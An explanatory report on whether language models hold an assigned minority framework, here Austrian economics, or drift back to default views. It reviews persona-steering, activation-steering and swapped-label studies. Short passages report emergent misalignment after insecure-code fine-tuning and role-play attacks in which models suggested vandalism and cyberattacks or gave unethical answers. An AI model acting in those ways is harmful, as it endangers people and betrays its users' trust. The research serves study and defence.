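# Do language models drift back to consensus views when asked to reason within a minority framework?

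## What it means to reason within an assigned framework

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People often ask these models to work from a particular point of view, for example to analyse a problem as one school of thought would, mark essays by one teacher's criteria, or predict how a certain judge will rule. The viewpoint or standards that someone tells a model to reason by are its *assigned framework*, and the answer it gives without one is its *default view*. It is an open question how often a model returns to its default view when it has been assigned a different framework.

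Suppose a user tells a model to reason as an economist of the Austrian school and asks what a government should do about a recession. The Austrian school, a minority tradition associated with Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, has an unusually definite answer, which is that the government should do nothing. Rothbard's *Economic Depressions*, a short statement of the school's theory of the business cycle, explains why so many shrewd entrepreneurs suddenly make losses at the same time. It argues that governments and central banks expand credit, which pushes interest rates below their natural level and leads businesses to make investments that real savings cannot sustain. Austrians call these malinvestments, and they believe the market recovers as these investments fail during the slump.

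A faithful answer therefore traces the recession to the credit boom before it and opposes stimulus, which would only prop up the bad investments and delay the correction. A drifting answer can look much the same for most of its length. It mentions malinvestment, artificially low interest rates and Hayek, but then recommends temporary public spending to support demand.

That answer keeps the school's vocabulary, but it takes closer reading to tell whether it keeps the premises. Rothbard's essay in the Mises Institute's *Economic Depressions* describes a rival view that the fault lies deep within the market economy and only massive government intervention can help. Rothbard objects that supply and demand always tend toward equilibrium, and that nothing in the general theory of markets would produce regular booms and busts. He therefore looks for a cause outside the market. A model that blames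 the slump on a collapse of consumer confidence has given up the premise that the cause lies outside the market, even if it still uses the school's terms.

A model can also accept the framework's premises but fail to draw an inference that follows from them. It might accept that cheap credit caused the boom but not conclude that more cheap credit would do more damage. It can also reach the framework's conclusion through reasoning from outside the framework. "No stimulus, because public debt is already too high" is a respectable argument, but it doesn't rely on malinvestment, and many economists who reject the Austrian theory could make it. An evaluation that checks only the conclusion would still count this answer as a success.

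### How a model comes by its default view

Developers build a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text. It gains most of its knowledge at this stage, including what it knows about Austrian economics. In *post-training*, developers train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and behaves as they want. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a chosen set of examples, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A user could fine-tune a model on books on Austrian economics.

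Other methods leave the weights unchanged and work through the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, usually by the developer or the company operating the product. *In-context examples* are worked cases that a user puts in the prompt for the model to imitate.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review of the research, argue that next-word prediction favours probable continuations and smooths over outliers, and that the training text already over-represents dominant cultures and ideologies. If so, a model asked about a recession will tend to recommend whatever most of its training text recommends, which puts minority schools at a disadvantage.

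Training on text prediction gives a reason to expect a model to hold conventional views by default, but it does not by itself show that those views will override an explicit instruction to reason within another framework. The most probable continuation depends on the preceding text, and after three paragraphs of Austrian economics, it is presumably more Austrian economics.

### Three things called consensus

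People who worry that models revert to "consensus" may mean the majority view in the training text, the consensus of experts, or the model's own default view. These often coincide but can differ. In this report, "drift" always means movement toward the model's default view.

The best measurements of the gap between models and experts come from economics. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) asked 15 models to rate 885 propositions from long-running polls of leading academic economists, on a five-point scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree". The prompt told each model to answer as an expert academic economist but named no school of thought. Depending on the model, the answer matched the economists' most common one between 45% and 65% of the time. Most misses were small, and every model was within one step of that answer at least 78% of the time.

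The models resembled one another more than they resembled the profession. On average, two models gave the same answer on 69.4% of propositions, while two economists did so on 39.1%. Some of that difference arises because models put about 60% of their answers in the category "Agree". Two models answering at random with their usual frequencies would match about 44% of the time, against roughly 28% for two economists. A good part of the gap remains after accounting for this, and it persists on the propositions that divide economists most.

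A default view can also depart from the published evidence in a consistent direction. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,056 findings from leading economics and finance journals on questions where supporters of free markets and supporters of government intervention would expect different results, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. They asked 20 models to predict the direction of each effect. On the 878 findings that supported one side, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the evidence favoured the interventionist expectation and 59.8% when it favoured the market one. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on the interventionist findings, and matching the questions for difficulty barely reduced the gap.

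Lee and colleagues compared versions of two models from the Chinese Qwen family from before and after post-training. Both models already had the tilt before post-training, and it grew afterwards, from 9.9 to 20.3 percentage points in the smaller model. This fits the idea that a default view begins in pretraining and post-training reshapes it. But three of the newer models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, leaned very slightly the other way.

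The studies also disagree on which way models lean in general. Gürdal and Torul found that most models' votes matched those of economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, the profession's market-oriented wing, somewhat more often than those of economists from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, but the models' written reasons leaned interventionist. We therefore can't assume that every model defaults to a Keynesian view. To show that a model drifted, researchers first have to find out how it answers the same question with no framework assigned.

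### Drift and the things that resemble it

*Drift* is the unannounced movement of a model's conclusions from the assigned framework toward its default view. A model that tells the user its answer no longer follows the Austrian theory has instead made a *stated departure*, which may be the right thing to do under developers' rules on role-play and honesty.

Several other failures are easy to confuse with drift. A model may refuse the role and give no answer. It may also hedge, describing what Austrians and Keynesians think and remarking that the matter is complex, without committing to either view. Hedging is common enough to distort measurements. In Gürdal and Torul's data, the economists chose "Strongly Agree" 13.1% of the time and the models 0.1%. When Gürdal and Torul instead inferred each model's position from the wording of its reasons, that category received 22.3% of the weight. The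 inference is shaky because it relies on comparing the text with reference statements that one of the tested models wrote, but it suggests that a model can argue fairly firmly and still give a cautious final answer. If the correct answer within the framework is emphatic, a cautious one will look like drift.

A *caricature* is an exaggerated or stereotyped version of the framework that its adherents would not accept. For example, a model asked to reason as an Austrian economist might answer every question about the recession by demanding that the state be abolished. It has moved away from its default view but gone too far. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that models asked to speak for a social group sometimes reproduce outsiders' stereotypes of it, and sometimes give only the group's average opinion and omit its internal disagreements.

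A model may also fail because it does not know the theory, as when it blames the slump on too much saving. Such errors need not point toward the default view. Ignorance seems unlikely to explain drift away from broad, well-documented viewpoints. To build their test, Lee and colleagues had four models state which result each camp would expect, and two economics professors who checked a sample accepted 93.6% and 98.35% of the classifications. The models could describe both sides' expectations well enough, even though their own predictions tilted toward one side. Ignorance may be a likelier explanation for small schools of thought that have little written about them.

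*Sycophancy* means agreeing with the user. If a user mentions spending the year lobbying for a stimulus package and the model ends up supporting stimulus, it may be agreeing with the user rather than drifting to its default view. A single answer can't show which happened. If the user had lobbied against the package, sycophancy would lead the model to oppose it, whereas drift goes toward the default view whoever is asking.

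### The adherence score

A simple number helps in comparing results. The *adherence score* is the distance a model has moved from its default, as a share of the distance it should have moved:

adherence score = (answer given − default answer) ÷ (framework's answer − default answer)

Suppose readers rate each answer about the recession from 0, for no stimulus, to 10, for a very large package. With no framework assigned, the model's answer rates 8. An answer that Austrian economists would accept as their own rates 2. When the model is told to reason as an Austrian, its answer rates 5. Its score is (5 − 8) ÷ (2 − 8), or 0.5, because it moved half of the distance from its default answer to the Austrian one. A score of 1 is full adherence, 0 is a full return to the default, and anything above 1 is exaggeration.

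The score covers only conclusions, so even the argument from public debt would get full marks. It also treats a 5 that comes from hedging the same as a 5 that comes from drift. And it is useless where the framework and the default nearly agree, because the denominator is then close to zero and a trivial change in wording can change the score enormously.

A model's default can also change with the details of the question, so a default measured on one version cannot be assumed to hold for another. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) asked five models, all now well out of date, to play a finance minister and rate from 0 to 100 whether the cabinet should adopt a large stimulus package. The average ratings ranged from 48.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 64.3 for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Sonnet's rating was about 42 points lower when the accompanying projections showed unemployment staying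 high under the package instead of low.

### Who needs adherence

How much a score of 0.5 matters depends on what the user wanted. Someone who wants good advice about a recession may be happy for the model to abandon a bad theory. A scholar developing a minority theory needs the model to say what follows from its premises, without quietly correcting the conclusions that look wrong to everybody else. An expert who hands over essays for grading needs the model to apply the expert's standards consistently from the first essay to the last. A lawyer preparing for a hearing needs to know what this judge will do, which the best reading of the law may not predict.

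Researchers who use models in place of human respondents have the most literal need for a model to reason within an assigned framework. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) gave a model the characteristics of real participants in that American survey, supplied the economic data of the time, and collected its forecasts. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) describes a similar but larger exercise, in which GPT-4o was given 2,368 economics-related personas and imitated a European Central Bank survey over 50 quarterly rounds.

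Hansen and colleagues report that the simulated forecasts resembled the human ones and were often more accurate. Greater accuracy is useful for forecasting, but it is a warning for anyone studying how forecasters think, because a simulation that systematically outperforms the people it simulates is no longer a faithful copy of them.

### What is known about schools of economics

Nobody appears to have published the experiment suggested by the recession example, which would assign a model a heterodox school (one outside the mainstream), ask it for policy advice, and have members of the school judge the result. The study closest in subject matter, *Ortho-Heterodox biases and the economist algorithms of ChatGPT* (Iazdi, 2023), measured only ChatGPT's default view. Iazdi asked economists at Brazilian universities to rate three answers that ChatGPT gave in April 2023 about Brazilian economic policy,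 on a scale from 0 (extremely orthodox) to 10 (extremely heterodox). The economists did not know who or what had written the answers.

Iazdi had expected an orthodox tilt, reasoning that mainstream economics makes up more of the training text. The 83 respondents gave average scores of 3.60 to the answer on interest rates, 4.94 to the one on taxes and 5.72 to the one on inequality. The overall average was 4.76, and Iazdi found no consistent bias either way. The evidence is thin because it comes from three answers by one early system, and most of the respondents called themselves heterodox, a group that tended to see the answers as more heterodox than other respondents did. The middling scores may also be largely due to hedging. When asked whether to raise or cut interest rates, ChatGPT explained when a central bank does each but didn't choose between them.

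Lee and colleagues came slightly closer to steering a model by putting a single worked example before each question, based on a finding that favoured either the market side or the interventionist side. The example's side made almost no difference on questions where the evidence favoured the market side: the commercial models averaged 66.5% correct after a market example and 66.9% after an interventionist one. But one example is a weak cue. The study did not tell the models to reason as market economists, and it scored them on getting the facts right rather than on following a school.

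Gürdal and Torul assigned viewpoints, though not heterodox ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer all 885 propositions as each of three prominent economists, Daron Acemoglu, John Cochrane and Emmanuel Saez. The answers of the simulated Cochrane, who is market-oriented, and the simulated Saez, who is not, differed by three or more steps on the five-step scale for 24% of the propositions and correlated at only 0.14. Naming a viewpoint can evidently change a model's answers substantially. However, these figures only measure how much the two simulations differ, and caricatures of the two economists would also differ widely.

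## How a model's default view is weighed against the prompt

Naming a different economist in the prompt was enough to change many of the model's answers. Whether an answer stays within an assigned framework depends on how strongly training favours the default view and how much evidence the prompt supplies against it.

### What pretraining leaves behind

The most likely continuation of a text isn't always true or what the user wants. For example, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, that a pretrained model was trained on a lot of code, both good and bad. It can write good code but often writes worse code, because good code isn't always the most likely continuation.

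In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) study models that take pictures as well as text. When a user shows such a model a picture of a peacock with three legs and asks how many legs are visible, it often answers "2". Peacocks normally have two legs, and this learned regularity, which Wang and colleagues call a *training prior*, overrides the evidence in the picture.

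Pretraining leaves a model able to argue from many points of view. To predict the next line of an essay by Hayek, a model needs some representation of how Hayek argues, and it needs the same for Keynes. Marks and colleagues call these learned characters *personas*. Pretraining therefore teaches the model how to give the Austrian answer, even though it also makes that answer improbable.

### One character out of many

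Post-training uses dialogues between a user and a character labelled the Assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that this process mostly selects and refines a character the model could already produce.

On one account, pretraining leaves a probability distribution over personas, including many guesses about what the Assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training dialogue then counts as evidence, raising the probability of guesses that fit the Assistant's reply and lowering the probability of those that don't. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a particular conversation can shift it again.

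The best evidence for this comes from fine-tuning that had unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. A model trained to use archaic names for birds sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example stating that the United States has 38 states. These side effects make more sense if one asks, as Marks and colleagues recommend, what sort of person would show both the trained behavior and the side effect. The broader damage from the insecure code disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it on request doesn't suggest malice.

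A developer might reward only caution and accuracy, but people who write cautiously and accurately probably also share certain views on fiscal policy. The Assistant could pick up those views as well, and they could affect how it reasons within an assigned framework. Lee and colleagues found that an existing tilt in two Qwen models grew during post-training, which is consistent with this explanation, although they didn't test it.

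Some behaviour is harder for the account to explain. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it doesn't, then apologised and confirmed that it does. People don't do this. Marks and colleagues suspect a failed attempt to portray a character with contradictory traits. They may be right, but if the account is flexible enough to explain this case, it could explain almost any behaviour.

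In another experiment, which bears more directly on drift, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user. The user says they will flip a coin and assign a harmless probability exercise if it lands heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and it showed the same bias across many variants of the message. The pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences evidently influenced what the model wrote as the user. They might also influence the policy advice it writes as an Austrian economist, though predicting a coin flip is very different from analyzing policy.

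Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they leave open whether a model could have goals that belong to none of its characters. Measurements inside the models also support the more modest claim that the Assistant is one character among many.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant in the *activations* of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

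The researchers compiled 275 roles, such as editor, consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers used a second model to rate how fully the first had adopted the role in each answer, and discarded the answers in which it had not. They averaged the first model's activations over the remaining answers to represent each role as a point in a high-dimensional space.

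The roles differed mainly along a few directions. The most important one ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and it ordered the roles almost identically in all three models. The model's ordinary answers fell close to the extreme end of this direction, near the consultants. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average for answers that fully took on a role.

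The axis seems to exist before post-training. The researchers added it to the activations of two models that had been pretrained but not trained as assistants, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions then described a therapist or consultant more often and a religious purpose less often.

Adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes is called *activation steering*. It lets researchers test whether the direction causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it. Lu and colleagues steered models playing 50 roles near the Assistant's end of the axis, such as lawyer and researcher. Without steering, the models typically accepted these roles but still identified as an AI. When Qwen, playing an economist, was asked "Where did you come from?", it said that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been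 born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made the models' prose mystical and theatrical.

Steering toward the Assistant had the opposite effect. In one test, the prompt told Llama to be an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. Llama suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts when steered toward the Assistant. This is a fair example of drift because the model still answers the question but replaces the extremist's advice with something the Assistant would say.

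The test on the 50 roles measured only who the model claimed to be, so it is less informative about frameworks than it looks. A model can say it is an AI and still reason well as an Austrian economist, and inventing a human past would not help it do so.

Lu and colleagues also tested longer conversations, of up to 15 turns, using other models to play the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the Assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Lu and colleagues call this movement away from the default "persona drift". It is the opposite of drift from an assigned framework, which takes a model back to its default.

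The main cause seems to be the user's latest message. From that message alone, the researchers could predict over half of the variation in where the next answer would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but very little of the change from the previous answer (R² of 0.10). Answers fell far from the Assistant after messages that disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model to describe its own experience, and near it after requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations. Therapy and philosophy conversations may simply contain many messages of the first kind, in which case length alone would matter less than subject.

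Ordinary requests can also move a role-playing model back toward the Assistant. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved the activations further from the Assistant, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved them back. After enough requests for explanations, Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently given unethical answers before. This is only one conversation with one model. But asking an Austrian economist what the government should do about a recession is much more like asking for practical advice than like therapy, so it may also make a model drop its role.

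Lu and colleagues also kept models near the Assistant using *activation capping*, which raises activations to a set point on the axis whenever they fall below it. The best settings reduced harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of those tests required a model to maintain an unusual viewpoint, so capping could conceivably make minority frameworks harder to hold. All three models were much less capable than frontier models, and none used extended reasoning.

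### Adding up the evidence

The persona selection account treats a conversation as evidence about who is speaking, and this can be made into simple arithmetic. Suppose that there are only two possibilities: the model should answer from the assigned framework, or it should answer as usual. The *prior odds* are the ratio of their probabilities before the model has seen any examples. Each in-context example multiplies those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the example would be under the framework than under the default. This is Bayes' rule, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

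log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios of the examples

Suppose the odds start at 20 to 1 in favour of the default view, and each worked Austrian answer in the prompt doubles the odds of the Austrian framework. After four examples, the odds for the framework are 16 to 20, a probability of 16/36, or 0.44. After five, they are 32 to 20, a probability of 0.62.

| Examples | Odds, framework to default | Probability of the framework |
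|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 4 to 20 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 16 to 20 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 32 to 20 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 256 to 20 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 20 | 0.98 |

As examples are added to the prompt, the probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A user would probably decide that examples don't work after trying two, but that they work very well after trying eight.

The choice of examples matters as much as their number. Austrian economists say that rent control causes shortages, but so do many mainstream economists, so an example making that claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and adding dozens more like it would change very little. An example that opposes stimulus in a deep recession is much stronger evidence, because the default view would be unlikely to produce it. An instruction such as "answer as an Austrian economist" can be added to the same sum, as one piece of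 evidence with a large likelihood ratio.

### A formula fitted to real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this arithmetic in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and five personas that it would not normally adopt, including a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 examples in which the assistant answered as one of these personas. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, so the researchers could measure the probability of "yes" or "no".

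They also steered the model. To find the right direction, they took its average activations on two contrasting sets of examples and subtracted one from the other. Their formula combines the two methods:

log posterior odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b is the prior log odds, which is negative when the model would not adopt the persona unprompted. The constants a and γ set how much the steering and the examples count, respectively, and α makes each additional example count for less than the one before it.

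With no steering and α equal to 0, this is the same sum as in the worked example. A larger α makes a strong default much harder to overcome. If α were 0.5, a value picked only for illustration, overtaking a default that starts 20 to 1 ahead would take 19 examples rather than five, and overtaking one that starts 400 to 1 ahead would take 75 rather than nine.

Because the effects of steering and examples add together, one can substitute for the other. With α still at 0.5, steering that cut the default's initial lead from 20:1 to 10:1 would reduce the number of examples needed from 19 to 12.

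The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fitting. It also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to overtake the default (r = 0.97). Results were broadly similar for two other small models and for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples.

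The formula can't predict how strongly a model will resist a new persona, because Bigelow and colleagues estimated its four constants from the model's behaviour on the same personas that they then predicted. They also chose personas that they expected a model to master within 128 examples, which excluded any framework that a model would never fully adopt. Steering follows the formula only within limits. When they steered too strongly, the answers degraded and the probabilities approached 50%.

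### Examples that contradict what a model has learned

In a harder test, researchers give the model examples that contradict something it already knows, usually by swapping the labels in a classification task. For example, the prompt might contain film reviews in which every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every hostile one "positive". A model that follows the examples will label a new favourable review "negative", while one that returns to its default will label it "positive". A codebook that redefines familiar categories creates the same conflict.

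In 2023, whether a model followed the prompt over its default view seemed to depend on its size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each class, with either normal or swapped labels. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a low score with swapped labels meant that the model was following the swap. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, then one of OpenAI's larger models, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with swapped ones. If it had followed the swap perfectly, it would have scored 9.7%, so its adherence score is about 0.84 when its accuracy with normal labels is used as the default. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models never fell clearly below chance.

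Fine-tuning mattered as well as size. With swapped labels, the accuracy of PaLM, a pretrained model from Google, fell to 31%, but the versions that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions never scored below chance. Learning to follow instructions had made the model worse at following examples that contradicted its knowledge. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further fine-tuning models to treat labels as arbitrary symbols restored their ability to follow swapped labels, even though this training included none.

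In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), Kossen, Gal and Rainforth were more sceptical that examples could fully override pretraining. They tested models from the Llama and Falcon families with every number of examples that would fit in the prompt. The models learned the swapped labels well enough to beat chance, but they remained much less certain of their answers than with normal labels. This gap levelled off instead of closing as examples were added. Telling the models about the swap helped when there were few examples but made no difference when there were many.

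Kossen and colleagues also replaced "positive" and "negative" with the letters A and B. The models learned these labels more slowly than normal ones but faster than swapped ones, and it made no difference which letter meant "positive". This matches the arithmetic, since a model has no prior reason to connect a good review with either letter.

The levelling-off may be limited to those older models. Bigelow and colleagues also ran a swapped-label test, using financial news and three labels, and their formula again fitted well (r = 0.96). The model eventually followed the swapped labels, though this took far more examples than adopting a persona had.

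Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight examples. The headline result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because the measure counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped label, and no answer can match both.

On one set of film reviews, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 90.4% with no examples to 47.4% after eight examples with swapped labels. A single swapped example had lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on such tasks, so the effect clearly grew with more examples. An accuracy of 47.4% gives an adherence score of about 0.53, but random guessing would score almost the same. The model may have followed the examples half of the time, or their conflict with its default view may have led it to guess.

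Fine-tuning seems to override a model's default better than examples in the prompt do. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested both on a task in which the model must decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Examples alone worked very badly, and fine-tuning did significantly better, especially when combined with examples.

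Nobody appears to have published a swapped-label test on today's largest text models. The newest related evidence is from October 2026, when Wang and colleagues edited images so that one property contradicted a model's likely default answer, as with the peacock's third leg. With 16 examples in the prompt, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose by 27.2 percentage points on the edited images and by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. This suggests that the examples did more than teach the model the task's format, which should have improved accuracy on both sets by similar amounts.

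Smaller versions of the model gained less, and shuffling the labels in their examples made little difference, which suggests that they barely used the examples' content. The larger models gained more, but their accuracy at reporting the number of legs in ordinary pictures of animals fell by 6 to 7 points. This may be because they had come to rely on counting, which is less reliable for them than recalling how many legs a dog has.

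These results are encouraging, but the examples in Wang and colleagues' experiment directed the model to something visible in the picture, whereas swapped labels require it to follow an arbitrary rule. Reasoning within a minority school of thought probably falls somewhere in between. A question about a recession doesn't contain the Austrian answer the way a picture shows a third leg, but the model has learned the Austrian argument from its training data.

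### What the arithmetic leaves out

The order of information in a prompt affects a model's answer, but the formula is a sum and doesn't account for order. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of normal and swapped examples, with the normal ones first, the swapped ones first, or the two kinds alternating. The models leaned toward whichever kind came last. An instruction at the top of a long prompt may therefore have less effect than the same instruction just before the question.

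The formula also doesn't explain why later examples add less. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would give the hundredth independent example as much weight as the first. Bigelow and colleagues added α to describe the diminishing returns that earlier researchers had observed in real models.

A more serious problem is that the two-way calculation predicts the wrong kind of failure. If the framework has a probability of 0.44, about 44% of answers should be Austrian throughout and the rest should be ordinary. The calculation gives no reason to expect answers that mix the two. Once an answer has opened in Austrian terms, the opening is evidence for the framework, so the rest should be Austrian too. An answer that explains malinvestment for three paragraphs and then recommends public spending should therefore be rare.

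One way to fix the calculation is to add a third possibility, that the speaker is the Assistant explaining Austrian economics to a user before giving its own advice. This speaker and a genuine Austrian are about equally likely to write three paragraphs on malinvestment, and more such paragraphs wouldn't help tell them apart, because the two differ only in what they recommend. If this is what happens, worked examples that only explain the theory will do little to prevent drift, and examples that use it to reach an unpopular conclusion should do much more. Bigelow and colleagues' formula can't test this because it compares only two possibilities at a time.

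## Naming a viewpoint or school of thought in the prompt

The simplest way to assign a framework is to name it, as in "Answer as an Austrian economist." This relies on the model having learned in pretraining what the label implies. Such labels change some models' answers a great deal and others' hardly at all.

### Labels, positions and examples

In the most direct comparison, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026, *Political Plasticity*) gave models a left-wing or right-wing leaning in three different forms and counted how many answers changed. They expanded a 20-item questionnaire from 1996 into 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom, with "yes" always meaning more freedom. The economic questions include whether the state should stop using taxes to subsidise art, and the personal ones include whether all voluntary sports should be legal, however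 violent.

In the first experiment, the system prompt contained only a label, for example an instruction to behave as a person with a "left" or "right" ideology. In the second, the researchers added positions on nine topics. On guns, the left-wing position was that comprehensive control saves lives, and the right-wing position was that ownership is a fundamental right. In the third, they put the leaning in the user's message instead, as four example questions answered as a left-wing or right-wing person would. The user's message in the first two experiments also had four examples, but these had random answers and covered neutral matters, such as whether to take off one's shoes indoors.

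The label had little effect on most models, including GPT-4.1, and the changes were often in inconsistent directions. The researchers were surprised that adding the nine positions barely helped. The political examples produced substantial shifts, mostly on the economic questions. These shifts grew steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine, which the log-odds model predicts because each example adds evidence. By contrast, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Gemma 2 2B shifted markedly on both sets of questions with either a label or examples.

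Bianchi and colleagues conclude that newer frontier models adapt reliably and that small and older ones do not. But Gemma 2 2B is both small and old, and GPT-4.1 is neither small nor especially old, so the conclusion is based mostly on two models from one developer. Even for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Gemma, the label's effect was much weaker when the researchers measured the average probability of "yes" instead of counting each model's most likely answers. For many of the changed answers, a small shift in probability must have been enough to turn a "no" into a "yes".

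The experiments also can't show that examples work better than descriptions, because the researchers changed both how the leaning was expressed and where it appeared in the prompt. The description came first, with the neutral examples between it and the question. Kossen and colleagues found, using swapped labels, that models tend to favor whatever comes last, so a description in the user's message might have worked better.

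Small shifts on the personal questions may occur even when a model fully adopts the viewpoint. The left-wing positions favoured abortion rights and same-sex marriage, which count as more freedom, but also vaccine mandates and gun control, which count as less, so the answers might largely cancel out in the total. Bianchi and colleagues also compared left-wing answers only with right-wing ones, not with the model's default view, so their results can't be converted into adherence scores.

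### Turning the questions around

As a check, Bianchi and colleagues rewrote the questions so that "yes" meant less freedom. A model that had really adopted a position should give the opposite answers. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Gemma 2 2B kept their political direction. Most of the others shifted more than before, but in the wrong direction.

One explanation is that the prompt changed how readily these models said "yes", whatever the question. Suppose a model says "yes" to 60 questions out of 100 after left-wing examples and to 50 after right-wing examples, with both the original and the reversed wording. The left-wing version would then seem to favour freedom on ten more questions with the original wording and to oppose it on ten more with the reversed wording, although its politics hadn't changed.

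Such a habit would explain the reversal but not why the shifts also became larger. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included similar questionnaires and that the models were more constrained when the wording was familiar. Under either explanation, much of the movement in most models had little to do with adopting a viewpoint, and testing only the original questions would not have shown this.

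The final experiment mixed both kinds of question, used nine political examples, and ran in six languages. The two GPT-5 models moved on both axes in every language. Most of the others moved little, and mainly on the personal questions. Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English.

### When the label suggests a different answer

People often hold views that their group's name doesn't suggest. An economist might accept the Austrian theory of the business cycle and still favour generous unemployment insurance. A user who wants the model to advise as that economist would has to give it both the label and the exception.

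Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested combinations like this. They used American survey data to find stances that are common or rare within a group, such as support for more military spending among political liberals. They told seven models to write statements as someone from a given group who holds a given stance, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported that stance or its opposite. Its judgements closely matched human raters' judgements. The table gives the average percentage of statements that supported the stance in the prompt.

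| Subject of the stance | No group named | Stance common in the group | Stance rare in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

On average, the models were 9.7 percentage points worse at expressing a stance that is rare in the named group than one that is common in it. Naming the group made almost no difference when the stance was common there. When the stance was political and rare in the group, naming the group lowered performance by about 16 points, even though the prompt stated the stance outright. Asked to write as a liberal with an unusual view, the models sometimes wrote what a typical liberal would say instead.

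The models failed to follow the assigned viewpoint, but this isn't drift, because their answers moved toward a stereotype of the group and not necessarily toward their default view. The default view seemed to matter little. Liu and colleagues also asked the models the original survey questions directly. A model argued the stance it chose there more reliably than the opposing one only 51.5% of the time, which is about chance. A model that prefers one side by default can evidently write a single statement for the other side just as well.

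The combinations in this experiment are fairly common. Of the Americans in the survey who called themselves liberal or conservative, 44.5% held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. However, the experiment used Llama 2, Tulu 2 and GPT-3.5, which are all long out of date. GPT-3.5 did well on race and gender, but its score on politics fell from 100% to 83.5%.

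Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on a frontier model. In the nearest follow-up, *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026), Chu, Pong and colleagues gave three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) the backstories of real survey respondents and had them predict each person's answers. With prompting alone, the models averaged 27% to 29% accuracy, and Chu and colleagues report that they often reverted to generic answers. All three scored exactly 13.8% on politics and 24.5% on journalism. This would happen if they chose the same options for every respondent, but a fault in the scoring could also produce it. A purpose-built training method raised average accuracy to only 38% to 41%.

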